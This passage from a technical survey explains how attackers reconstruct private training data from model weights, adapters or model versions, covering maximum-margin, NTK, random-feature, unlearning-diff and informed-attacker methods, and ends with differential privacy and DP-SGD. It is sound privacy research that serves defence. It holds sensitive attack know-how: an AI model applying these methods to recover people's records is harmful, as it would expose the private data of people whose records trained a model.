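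Blends are a more serious problem in networks designed to ignore reflections or rotations. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, proved that for such a network, replacing a candidate image with its reflection doesn't change the attack's objective. In their experiments, the search often drifted towards the average of the versions, which was symmetrical and had lost much of the detail. Finding either version alone would matter less, because a mirrored photograph of a face still identifies the person. The results on handwritten digits were much better when the candidates had to be outputs of an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images. This is a stronger prior than a pixel range, but it still requires no data resembling the training set.

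A stronger prior can also make false reconstructions more convincing. According to Refael and colleagues, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (*Training Data Reconstruction*, 2024) found in experiments that the results depend heavily on where the search starts, and that the search can produce plausible images that were never in the training set. Clustering exposes such images only if separate searches converge on real examples more often than on false ones.

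The attacker also can't judge how accurate a reconstruction is by how low the objective gets. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked Haim and colleagues' search on a network trained on 500 examples. The objective fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved only at first and then moved away from the training images. When the search stalled, Shen and colleagues split candidates in two, choosing the direction that would reduce the objective most. This gave the search a new way to move and produced better results. Refael and colleagues use nearly the same operation to construct false training sets, so splitting helps an attacker in some situations even though it also proves that the solution isn't unique.

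### When the weights identify the training set

Some networks' weights do determine the examples on the margin. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2025) proves that an attack based on the condition works in some restricted cases. According to Refael and colleagues, the guarantees rely on assumptions such as each example being a single number. The result is compatible with *No Prior, No Leakage* because the two papers concern different kinds of data.

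Shen and colleagues studied how the answer depends on the activation function. They considered networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power instead of applying ReLU. With a power of one, the network is linear and the condition determines only the sum of λ_i y_i x_i over all the examples. The weights (1, −1) of the linear classifier above, for instance, could also have come from a single example, (0.5, −0.5), with label +1 and λ = 2.

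With a power of two, the condition depends on products of pairs of input values, so different training sets can still be indistinguishable. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights and the same label, can't be told apart from (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). In both cases, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 1, as do the squares of the second coordinates, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 0. But the cubes of the first coordinates add up to 1 for the first pair and 0.728 for the second. Shen and colleagues proved that with a power of three or more, a wide enough network almost always determines every example on the margin, if the examples are linearly independent and have length 1.

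The required width is far greater than that of any network anyone has attacked. With a power of three and d input values, the hidden layer needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is 307,720 for handwritten digits and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photographs. Haim and colleagues' layers had 1,000. Shen and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, whose piecewise-linear gradients make merging and splitting possible. The theorem shows that finished weights can identify training examples in principle, but it doesn't explain why the attacks on ReLU networks succeeded.

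For ReLU networks, the maximum-margin condition doesn't generally determine the training set unless the attacker knows something more. This may be as simple as the range of pixel values, and later attacks use the starting weights or the rest of the training set. Golbari and colleagues used a large pool of candidate records that included the training set. With the candidates fixed, the λ values are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear. They have at most one solution if the candidates' gradients are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more candidates than weights. The attacker then takes the records with large λ values as likely training examples.

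This attack is a form of membership inference rather than reconstruction. On three image datasets, it outperformed earlier membership attacks when the attacker knew nothing about the training procedure. It remained competitive when the pool contained only a tenth of the training set.

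## Attackers who also know the starting weights

A model's final weights combine its starting weights with everything that training added. The attacks on finished classifiers rely on the starting weights either becoming negligible after long training or being erased by weight decay. An attacker who has the starting weights can subtract them instead.

Suppose a linear model predicts w·x, starts at w = (1, 1) and trains on one record, x = (2, 1), whose correct answer is 8. The gradient is always a multiple of the record, so training can only move the weights along (2, 1). Training stops at (3, 2), where the prediction is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Subtracting the starting weights from the final weights gives (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), which points in the direction of the record, although the final weights themselves do not.

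Attackers often have both the starting and final weights, because many developers fine-tune a public model instead of training one from scratch. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose makers published the weights from before and after fine-tuning but not the fine-tuning data. Participants in federated learning receive successive versions of the model, and a company that releases an updated model gives its customers two versions to compare. If a developer starts from secret random weights, however, an attacker can't subtract them from the final weights, and Balle and colleagues' attack, which assumes an informed attacker, fails too.

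### Gradients that add up to the weight change

With a squared-error loss, one training step on all the examples changes the weights by

η Σ_i (y_i − f(θ; x_i)) ∇_θ f(θ; x_i)

where f is the model's output and y_i is the correct answer for example i. The gradients ∇_θ f depend on the current weights, so they usually change from step to step. A server that receives the total of fifty local steps faces the same difficulty. In a very wide network, though, each weight moves so little that these gradients stay almost constant, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. Every step then adds multiples of the same gradients, and the whole of training comes to

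θ_final − θ_start = Σ_i α_i ∇_θ f(θ_start; x_i)

Here α_i is the learning rate times the sum of example i's errors over all the steps.

In *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024) search for images and values of α_i that satisfy this equation. The search resembles the maximum-margin attack but uses the weight change instead of the final weights. It doesn't need unusually small starting weights, and it works even if the developer stops training early. Loo and colleagues proved that only the real training set satisfies the equation exactly if the network is infinitely wide and every example has length 1. Refael and colleagues call these conditions somewhat unrealistic.

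In experiments on real networks, the attack worked better the more closely the network matched the theory. Loo and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on 20 to 500 handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, for a million steps at a low learning rate. The best reconstructions from networks with 4,096 neurons per layer looked identical to the originals apart from slight noise. With 1,024 neurons per layer and 200 digits, the attack reconstructed about 80 images well, and the rest were much worse. Reconstructions were worse when the gradients had changed more during training, and they improved when the researchers held the gradients fixed.

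The equation also shows which examples are most exposed. When the model fits an example slowly, the errors on that example add up to a large α_i, so the example accounts for more of the weight change. Slowly fitted examples tend to be unusual images, while an image that the starting model already predicts correctly barely changes the weights. Removing the exposed images doesn't solve the problem. Loo and colleagues started with 900 training images and repeatedly deleted the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct, shrinking the network each time, and other images became easier to reconstruct.

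### Counting weights against unknown values

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, asked how large a model must be before an attacker can recover its whole training set. They studied random-feature models, which have a fixed, random first layer and a trainable last layer that starts at zero. The first layer turns each image x into a list of features φ(x), which is also the gradient of the output with respect to the last layer's weights. These gradients stay fixed during training because the first layer never changes, so the last layer, having started at zero, ends up with weights that are exactly a weighted sum of the training images' features. The attacker looks for a set of images whose features can add up to the same weights.

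A model with p trainable weights can fit n labels once p reaches n, because each label supplies one equation. Recovering the images is harder because each has d unknown values, so the attacker needs about dn equations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 of them have

100 × 3,072 = 307,200 unknowns.

Iurada and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 50 images of frogs and 50 of trucks. The models fitted all the labels once they had more than 100 weights, but the reconstruction error fell only when the number of weights reached around 307,200. With ten times that number, they recovered all 100 images, which looked the same as the originals. In another run, some images came out as photographic negatives. This happens with ReLU because the features of an image and its negative are too similar, and adding a second activation function fixed it.

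The attacker doesn't need to know the exact number of training images but should overestimate it. With too many candidate images, the attack recovered the full training set plus some duplicates, while with too few it produced images that overlapped.

The same pattern appeared in fully connected and residual networks with every layer trained, but there Iurada and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. They recovered 100 CIFAR-10 images from a two-layer network with ten outputs and four times as many last-layer weights as unknowns. Such a network has 122,880 hidden neurons, with about 1.2 million weights in the last layer and 377 million in the first. An ordinary ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights in its last layer, fewer than the number of values in two CIFAR-10 images. The attacker also needs the last layer's starting weights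 and the final weights of every layer.

Iurada and colleagues proved part of the pattern for random-feature models. If p is much larger than dn, and the candidates' features can be combined to give the features of every training image, then each candidate must be close to a real training image. Several candidates could still be copies of the same image, which the proof rules out only for training sets of two images. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows every combination of the training images' features, but a real attacker knows only one, the trained weights. Matching that one combination was enough in the experiments.

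They suspect that nobody can recover a whole training set when p is far below dn, because p weights of fixed precision can't hold enough bits to specify dn values. A small model may still expose some of its training examples, particularly unusual ones.

### A guarantee for finite networks

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, May 2026) proved that the attack works on random-feature models of finite width. If the search finds the best possible solution, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction that is closer to it than any two training examples are to each other.

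The width in the theorem is far greater than the width that was enough in the experiments. It grows with d and with the fourth power of a ratio that is at least n. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, those two factors alone come to

(2 × 3,072 + 1) × 100⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹¹

before the theorem's other constants, compared with the measured threshold of around 307,200. The theorem therefore shows that some finite width is enough but gives little idea of which real models are at risk.

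Tansley and colleagues also showed that the requirement falls if all the examples lie in a subspace of r dimensions, where r is smaller than d. Then r numbers describe each example, so r replaces d in the bound. Any 100 images lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, so an attacker who knew that subspace would have 100 × 100 = 10,000 unknowns instead of 307,200.

The attacker can estimate the subspace from the change in the first layer's weights. As in gradient inversion, each training step adds error signals times inputs to those weights, so without weight decay, every row of the total change is a weighted sum of training inputs. In a test on 100 artificial records with 60 values each, all in a 30-dimensional subspace, this estimate worked as well as knowing the true subspace and roughly halved the width needed for a good reconstruction. The guarantee doesn't cover this method, because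 the first layer of a random-feature model is never trained and its weights don't change.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Tansley and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 images reasonably well from five-layer fully connected networks. In the wider networks, using only the last layer's weights gave better results than using all the weights and took much less time. Nobody has proved that the real training set is the only solution for such networks or that a search will find it. Both proofs for random-feature models also exclude ReLU, the activation function used in most of the experiments.

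### Classifiers built on public image models

Loo and colleagues tested their attack on a more realistic target, a public ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on small sets of images. One set had a single photograph of each of 200 bird species, and another had five CIFAR-10 images per class. They recovered some of the images, but with limited quality. The small training sets should have helped the attack, because a model that needs little further training stays close to its starting weights.

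The attack by Oz and colleagues on small classifiers built on public image models is an intermediate case. The attacker knows the public model exactly but not the small classifier's starting weights, so the attack relies on weight decay to make those starting weights unimportant.

Knowing the public model still helps, because it lets the attacker search for embeddings instead of pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, 100 colour photographs have about 15 million unknown values. Their embeddings have only 768 values each, or 76,800 in total, and the classifier has about 385,000 weights. A single linear layer with one output would have about 769 weights, roughly the number of unknowns in one embedding. Oz and colleagues suggest that having so few weights may be why their attack does poorly on linear classifiers.

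The attacker must then turn the embeddings back into photographs, and this step can lose more detail than the search does. When Oz and colleagues inverted the true embeddings of training photographs, the resulting images differed from the originals, and some of the attack's reconstructions looked more like these images than like the original photographs. A better inversion method could therefore improve the attack on existing classifiers. They did not test the attack on classifiers whose developers had also fine-tuned the public model.

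### Finding substitutes for private text

A search can't adjust tokens gradually, so for fine-tuned language models, Morris and colleagues select existing text instead of generating it. Their method, SELECT, uses the fine-tuned model to label a pool of public documents, then computes the gradient each document would produce. It picks documents one at a time so that training on them together would move the starting model towards the fine-tuned one. Choosing the documents that match best individually works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates.

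To test the selection, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three classification tasks. They used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on those and compared its accuracy with that of models trained on random passages or on the real data:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
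| Film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The weight change carries information about the task, but the selected passages are substitutes for the training data. SELECT can only return documents that are already in the pool, so it can't produce an unpublished clinical note. The selected passages were also barely closer to the real news data than random passages were, scoring 1.07 versus 1.11 on a distance measure based on sentence meaning. Real training examples scored 0.685 in a separate check of the measure.

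If the private data has leaked onto the web, the method might help an attacker locate it. When Morris and colleagues included the real data in the pool, the selection improved as the real data's share grew. But any selection from such a pool would contain more real records as that share grew, so the result doesn't prove SELECT can tell real records from similar public ones.

### How much an adapter can hold

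Developers who fine-tune with LoRA often publish only the adapter, a small set of added weights that other people combine with a public model. The adapter is the weight change, so anyone who downloads it has what these attacks need without subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much training data a LoRA adapter can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it has stored the other 404. Adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with about 3.95 when the researchers fine-tuned all of the same small model. Capacity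 depended on the adapter's position as well as its size. At about 37,000 weights, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 50% more than adapters on the attention layers.

For a model with half a billion weights, the smallest type of adapter, applied to all its layers, had 550,000 weights and stored about 2.5 bits in each, for a total of about 1.4 million bits (170 kilobytes). That is enough for many short private records, and more if the text is predictable, but far too little for a large fine-tuning dataset.

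Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily fill this capacity, and the training method affects what the adapter stores. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in some training records. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the given answers, stored 92% of the secrets' bits. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own correct answers, stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one. The researchers measured what the adapter contains using records they already had, so an attacker would still need a way to extract the secrets.

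A fine-tuned model can also reveal the domain of its training data, a coarser leak that is easier to demonstrate. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small language model on datasets from five domains, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier then predicted the domain of adapters trained on datasets it had never seen. It was right for 64% of adapters when it used the model's answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", and for 61% when it used internal activations, compared with 20% for guessing.

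Predictions based on statistics about the adapter's weights were right for only 42% of the datasets, and with so few datasets that result could be chance. The statistics measured the size of the weight changes but not their direction, so they probably missed much of the information in the weights. A company with a secret project may care if an attacker learns that its adapter was trained on medical data, but this doesn't reveal any patient's record.

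### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

Two versions of a model can reveal the most when they differ by a single record. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider a company that retrains its model without one person's data after a deletion request. They attack simple models, such as linear regression, which people usually regard as low-risk. A strong membership inference attack they ran on linear models of census data did little better than guessing.

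Let β₊ be the weights before the deletion and β₋ the weights after it. For linear regression,

C(β₊ − β₋) = e x

where x is the deleted record and e is the new model's error on it. C is a table that gives, for each pair of features, the sum of their products over all the original training records. Multiplying by C is necessary because features such as age and income are correlated, so removing one record also changes how the model divides the effect between them.

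For example, suppose three people have the feature values 0, 2 and 3 and the answers 0, 0 and 7. The best-fitting line for all three is 2x − 1, so the weights are (2, −1), with the constant last. Without the third person, the weights are (0, 0). If each record is written with a 1 for the constant, C has the rows (13, 5) and (5, 3), and multiplying it by the difference in weights, (2, −1), gives (21, 7). Dividing by the last entry gives (3, 1), the deleted record. The last entry is also the new model's error on that record. The new model predicts 0, so the missing answer is 0 + 7 = 7.

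A real attacker doesn't have C, because computing it requires the training data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records of the same kind. The estimate can be off by a constant factor, because the final division cancels it. On income data from New York, California and Texas, they recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. For logistic regression and other classifiers, the formula is approximate, but many reconstructions were very close. The attack also works on a linear model trained on fixed embeddings, although the attacker then has to invert the recovered embedding, as Oz and colleagues did.

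The company in this example deleted the record correctly. Bertran and colleagues retrained each model from scratch, so the record had no influence on the new version. The leak comes from comparing the old and new versions, and it exposes the person who asked for more privacy. Some models leak in this way even when the attacker can't see their weights. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that an attacker who can only query a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training record, can sometimes recover a deleted record completely by querying the classifier before and after the deletion.

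The attack on linear regression requires both sets of weights, suitable public data and a single deletion between the two versions. If the company handles several deletion requests at once, the same calculation gives the sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and the attacker has to separate them. Releasing updates less often would therefore give some protection, but not to someone whose request is the only one in that period.

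## Attackers who know every training record but one

Bertran and colleagues isolated a deleted record by comparing a model's weights before and after the deletion. An attacker who already has all the other training records needs only one set of weights, because they can calculate what the known records contributed and attribute the rest to the missing one. Balle and colleagues study this informed attacker, who has the released weights, the training algorithm with all its settings, and every training record except the target. The attacker may also have some information about the target, such as a collection of similar records.

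Balle and colleagues assume the attacker knows this much mainly because any defence that stops this attacker also stops weaker ones, and because differential privacy already protects one record against someone who knows the rest. Developers have every training record, so they can also run the attack themselves before release to measure how much the weights reveal about any one record. Balle and colleagues accept that even a better version of their attack wouldn't lead to practical attacks by outsiders, because the threat model assumes the attacker knows too much.

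### Finding the missing point from a fitted line

Linear regression with one feature picks the intercept a and the slope b that make the total squared error as small as possible. Let e = a + bx − y be the error on a record, meaning the prediction minus the actual value. With the loss ½e², the record's gradient is e for the intercept and ex for the slope. At the best fit, no small change in a or b reduces the total loss, so the gradients of all the records add up to zero:

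Σ e_i = 0 and Σ e_i x_i = 0

The attacker can compute every term except the missing record's, which must cancel the sum of the others.

Suppose the attacker knows the points (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the developer publishes the line y = 0.5 + 0.5x, fitted to three points by least squares. The line predicts 0.5 and 1 at the known points, so the errors there (prediction minus actual value) are 0.5 and −1. All three errors must sum to zero, so the missing error is 0.5. The errors multiplied by their x values must also sum to zero. The known products sum to −1, so the missing error times the missing x is 1, and x = 1/0.5 = 2. The line predicts 1.5 there, which is 0.5 too high, so the missing point is (2, 1).

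The same division recovers an input from a fully connected layer, with the bias in place of the intercept. Balle and colleagues proved that it works for any number of features and for logistic regression, where e is the predicted probability minus the label. If the developer penalised large weights, the penalty adds a term that the attacker can compute from the weights. For linear regression without an intercept, the attacker must already know the missing answer, and still gets two candidate records.

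The attack doesn't depend on overfitting. The line in the example misses all three points, and a line fitted to a million records would satisfy the same two equations. The attack can't recover a record that the model fits perfectly, because that record's error is zero and it adds nothing to either sum. The starting weights don't matter either, since the loss has a single minimum. But training has to reach that minimum, and in a large dataset, stopping slightly short of it could hide one record's small contribution.

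The attack fails if two records are missing. If the attacker knew only (0, 0), infinitely many pairs would fit the published line, including the real pair, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a false one, (2, 3) and (3, 1). Errors in the known records also cause errors in the reconstructed one. If the attacker recorded the second point as (1, 2.2) instead of (1, 2), they would calculate the missing point as about (1.7, 0.7) rather than (2, 1).

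However, for linear regression the attacker can compute both sums without the individual records, using only five totals over the known records, which are the number of records and the sums of x, y, x² and xy. Here these are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the known errors add up to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −0.5, as before. Someone with detailed enough summary statistics on everybody else could therefore run the attack, which makes it less far-fetched than the definition suggests. In its analysis of training with added noise, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) similarly gives the attacker the sum of the other records' gradients at every step.

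### A second network that maps weights to images

A neural network's loss has many minima, so no such formula exists for it. Balle and colleagues instead have the attacker learn from examples how a change in the missing record changes the weights:

1. Collect thousands of stand-ins for the missing record, such as other photographs of the same kind.
2. For each stand-in, train a copy of the model on the known records plus that stand-in, from the same starting weights as the released model.
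3. Train a second network, the reconstructor, to take a copy's weights as input and output the stand-in that produced them.
4. Give the reconstructor the released weights.

They tested this on small classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), with 10,000 known images, and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000. For each dataset they trained 1,000 target models, each with a different missing image, and averaged the mean squared error of the reconstructions.

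A nearest-neighbour baseline picks the image in the attacker's collection closest to the missing one. This is a demanding standard, because a real attacker couldn't make that choice without seeing the missing image. A reconstruction that beats the baseline is closer to the missing image than anything the attacker already had. The attack's error averaged 0.0089 on the digits, against 0.0232 for the baseline, and 0.0049 on the photographs, against 0.0291.

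On the digits, the reconstructions were already good with 1,000 copies, but beating the baseline on average took about 8,000. On the photographs, it took about 10,000. Each copy took little compute because the target models were small, with about 8,000 weights for digits and 55,000 for photographs. The reconstructor for the photographs had 226 million weights, and it grew to over 400 million when Balle and colleagues doubled the size of the target. An ordinary image classifier has millions of weights, so the attack would need a much more efficient design to work on one.

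The digit classifiers were over 94% accurate on new images, and the photograph classifiers about 40%. Neither overfitted much. Accuracy on the training images was less than 1 percentage point higher for digits and about 5 points higher for photographs. The photograph classifiers were inaccurate partly because they were trained on a tenth of the usual data, to leave enough images for stand-ins. With 50,000 known photographs and stand-ins from CIFAR-100, accuracy rose to about 50% and the reconstructions were slightly better. The attack could therefore still recover a missing photograph when the training set contained 50,000 others, though only from a classifier too inaccurate to deploy.

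### Which assumptions the attack needs

Balle and colleagues changed one condition at a time. The table gives the average squared error, and an attack succeeds by their standard if its error is below the baseline.

| Condition | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 known digits or 50,000 known photographs | 0.0094 | 0.0039 |
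| Larger target model | 0.0079 | 0.0047 |
| Longer training of the target | 0.0121 | 0.0094 |
| Attacker sees only some layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Attacker sees only output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack can work without access to the target model's trained weights. In the test with output scores, the attacker sent the target model 200 digits or 500 photographs, recorded the scores for every class, and gave those to the reconstructor in place of the weights. Keeping a model behind a query service is therefore not enough to stop an informed attacker, at least if the service returns full scores. The attacker still had to know the starting weights to train the copies.

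The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights. For the digits, Balle and colleagues tried to compensate by training 500 copies of the model from different starting weights for each of 10,000 stand-ins, but the error didn't improve. They then tried the easier task of telling whether a given digit was in the training set. The loss on that digit perfectly separated models trained with it from models trained without it when all of them started from the same weights, but the two groups overlapped almost completely when the starting weights varied. The random start changes the final weights far more than one record does, so the record's effect may be impossible to detect.

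The order of the training data matters less. If the developer trains on small random batches and the attacker doesn't know the random seed, the attack still works at a low learning rate but works less well at a high one. ReLU is a more serious obstacle, because most modern networks use it. Balle and colleagues used a smoother activation function by default, and their attack on photographs failed with ReLU. They found that more than 60% of the weights received no update from the missing record, which probably gives the reconstructor less information.

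Knowing every other record may matter less here than it does in regression. A reconstructor built around one set of digits also worked, without adjustment, on models trained on an entirely different set. For the photographs, a reconstructor needed only a few new copies to adapt.

*Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (Cherubin, 2026) applied the same approach to a census table. The attacker targeted a logistic regression model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and trained 100,000 copies to learn how the weights depend on the missing person. Compared with guessing the median of each column, the attack reduced the average error by 67% for age, to 4.7 years, but by only 30% for weekly working hours, to 8.7 hours. It also gave a range for each value. For age, the range averaged 15 years and contained the true value 91% of the time, which could help an attacker who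 has other clues. Cherubin calls the assumptions idealised. The errors still understate what the weights reveal, because the exact division also applies to logistic regression and would return the whole record if training had reached the minimum.

### Small training sets without the other records

If a training set is small enough, an attacker may not need to know the other records. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) attacked classifiers built from a pre-trained image model by training only new final layers on 10 to 40 images. The attacker knows the training method, the number of images and the kind of data, but not the images themselves or the random seed. In each experiment, Maciazek and Allison trained 2.56 million copies of the classifier on different small sets, then used the copies to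 train a reconstructor to output an image close to one in a classifier's training set.

This attacker succeeds by matching any of the training images, which can happen by chance. Suppose a generic face has a 1% chance of being close enough to any one training image. An attacker who always outputs that face, without looking at the weights, has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of matching at least one image in a set of 40, and a 99% chance in a set of 500. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measured how often a reconstruction matched an image in an unrelated training set.

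With 10 training images, 64% of the reconstructed digits matched a real training image, compared with 2% by chance. For faces, 44% matched, compared with 0.3% by chance. Under a stricter definition of a match, with a chance rate of 1%, the success rate fell from 39% with 10 training images to 4% with 40 for faces, and from 43% to 5% for digits. This is good evidence of leakage from very small sets, such as the few examples of a rare condition, but little evidence about sets of hundreds.

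The attacker nearly knew the starting weights, because Maciazek and Allison drew them from a very narrow range around zero. The attack's success therefore need not contradict the finding that starting weights are essential. Widening the range weakened the attack and eventually made it fail, although by then the classifiers were also much less accurate.

### Who could know nearly everything

*Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) considers it not very plausible that an attacker knows almost every record, and *Statistical Privacy* (2025) also notes that attackers usually know less. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) places the typical attacker somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing almost everything, since everyone who contributes data knows at least their own share. In the multiple sclerosis project, the other two sites could have pooled all their scans and still lacked those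 of the small German centre. The regression example shows how much harder even two missing records are to reconstruct than one.

A more realistic attacker knows the other records because they supplied them. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends the strong threat model partly because it covers attackers who poison the training data. Someone could fill an open data collection with invented records and wait for a real person to contribute. A former employee with last month's copy of a database would also know every record but one if only one person had been added since.

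Attackers can also learn more after a model is released. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that somebody may later publish the information an attacker lacks, when it is too late to retract the output. According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), advocates of differential privacy also make this argument, but organisations that deploy differential privacy reply that the all-but-one attacker doesn't match the risks they actually see. Both can be right, because the possibility of future leaks is a good reason not to rely on the attacker's ignorance, but a leak is unlikely to expose every record except one.

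Another objection is that an attacker who knows all the records but one has little left to learn. This is true if the harm is counted over the whole dataset, since 999 of 1,000 patients, for example, have already lost their privacy by other means. It is not true for the remaining patient, whose record is still private. The objection is stronger when the attacker is an insider, because someone who can get 999 records from a hospital's database can probably get the last one from there too, without attacking a model.

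In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) dispute the claim that differential privacy already assumes an informed attacker. In their example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. The results may reveal something about Ada's genes through Byron's answer as well as her own. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's own answer on the results, whatever anyone else knows. Promising that the results reveal little about Ada's genes requires an extra assumption, for instance that the attacker already knows everyone else's answers, including Byron's. On this account, the informed attacker is one way of interpreting the guarantee and not part of its definition. Balle and colleagues' other reason for choosing this attacker doesn't depend on the disputed claim.

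The choice of attacker matters more when an organisation wants to estimate its risk. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025), Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, including Balle, accept the worst-case attacker as a good basis for defining privacy but say it gives little insight into how much attackers who know less could recover. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) calls worst-case reasoning natural where the consequences would be immense, but says it is otherwise often better to plan for the most likely outcome.

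Unlike most other attackers, an informed attacker can check whether a reconstructed record is correct. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) objects that somebody who reconstructs a record has no objective way to tell whether it was in the training data. An informed attacker can add the candidate to the known records, retrain and see whether this produces the released weights. In the regression example, adding (2, 1) reproduces the published line and no other point does. For a neural network, the attacker also needs to know the starting weights and any other random choices made in training. If the attacker lacks only one yes-or-no entry, such as a diagnosis, they can train the model with each answer and keep the one that reproduces the released weights.

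### Turning a membership test into reconstruction

Domingo-Ferrer estimates that nobody can run a membership test on every possible record once the unknown part holds about 64 bits of information. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that an attacker who knows none of the training records in advance can still recover training records by testing a list of candidates, if the attacker designs the distribution that produces the records.

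For a training set of n records, the attacker draws a list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small number that limits the chance of failure. The training set is a random sample from this list. After training, the attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those that pass. The proof holds for any training algorithm and any membership test that finds a reasonable share of the real records and has a false-positive rate of at most about δ²/n².

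With 100 training records and δ = 0.1, the list has 100,000 candidates, and the test may wrongly accept only about one false candidate in a million. The attacker can then expect 0.1 false records. If the test detects 30% of the real records, the attacker recovers about 30 of them, very likely with no false ones. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would return the same 30 records mixed with about 1,000 false ones. Golbari and colleagues' attack on image classifiers also picks training records out of a pool of candidates, so it too needs a lower false-positive rate as the pool grows.

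Levi and Dagan then removed the need to test every record. They built distributions in which the records fall into a manageable number of categories, each with very many members, and showed how to compute one candidate per category from the trained model. For a family of convex problems, they conclude that any algorithm accurate on every distribution must reveal a constant fraction of its training records on at least one of them. The theorem requires very large records. For 100 training records, the dominant term in the requirement is at least 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, values per record.

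The attacker needs only samples from the distribution, not its exact parameters, but must choose the distribution to suit the training algorithm. Levi and Dagan prove that, given enough data, a developer can protect any single distribution known in advance. The developer works out the best answer for that distribution beforehand, releases it whenever the training data appear to come from that distribution, and trains normally otherwise. The released answer reveals nothing about individual records except that the data looked as expected. Their result therefore rules out an algorithm that is both accurate and safe on every distribution, but it doesn't show that any particular model trained on real data is vulnerable.

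## How much noise prevents reconstruction

Adding random noise during training limits what a model reveals about any one record, even if the developer can't predict what attackers will know. Too much noise spoils the model, so the developer needs to know how little is enough. Most of the mathematical limits on reconstruction assume an informed attacker, so they also cover attackers who know less.

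### Differential privacy in training

Let M be a randomised training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with budget ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

δ is a small allowance, often 10⁻⁵, for rare outputs that exceed the limit. If both ε and δ were zero, each output would have the same probability whatever the dataset, so the model could learn nothing from the data.

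*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates the privacy budget ε with randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each person privately flips coins to decide how to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question, and gives the true answer 75% of the time. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

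The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in two ways. The developer first clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. The developer then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every entry of the sum, where σ is called the noise multiplier. Clipping keeps any one example from moving the sum by more than C, so noise in proportion to C can mask any example's contribution.

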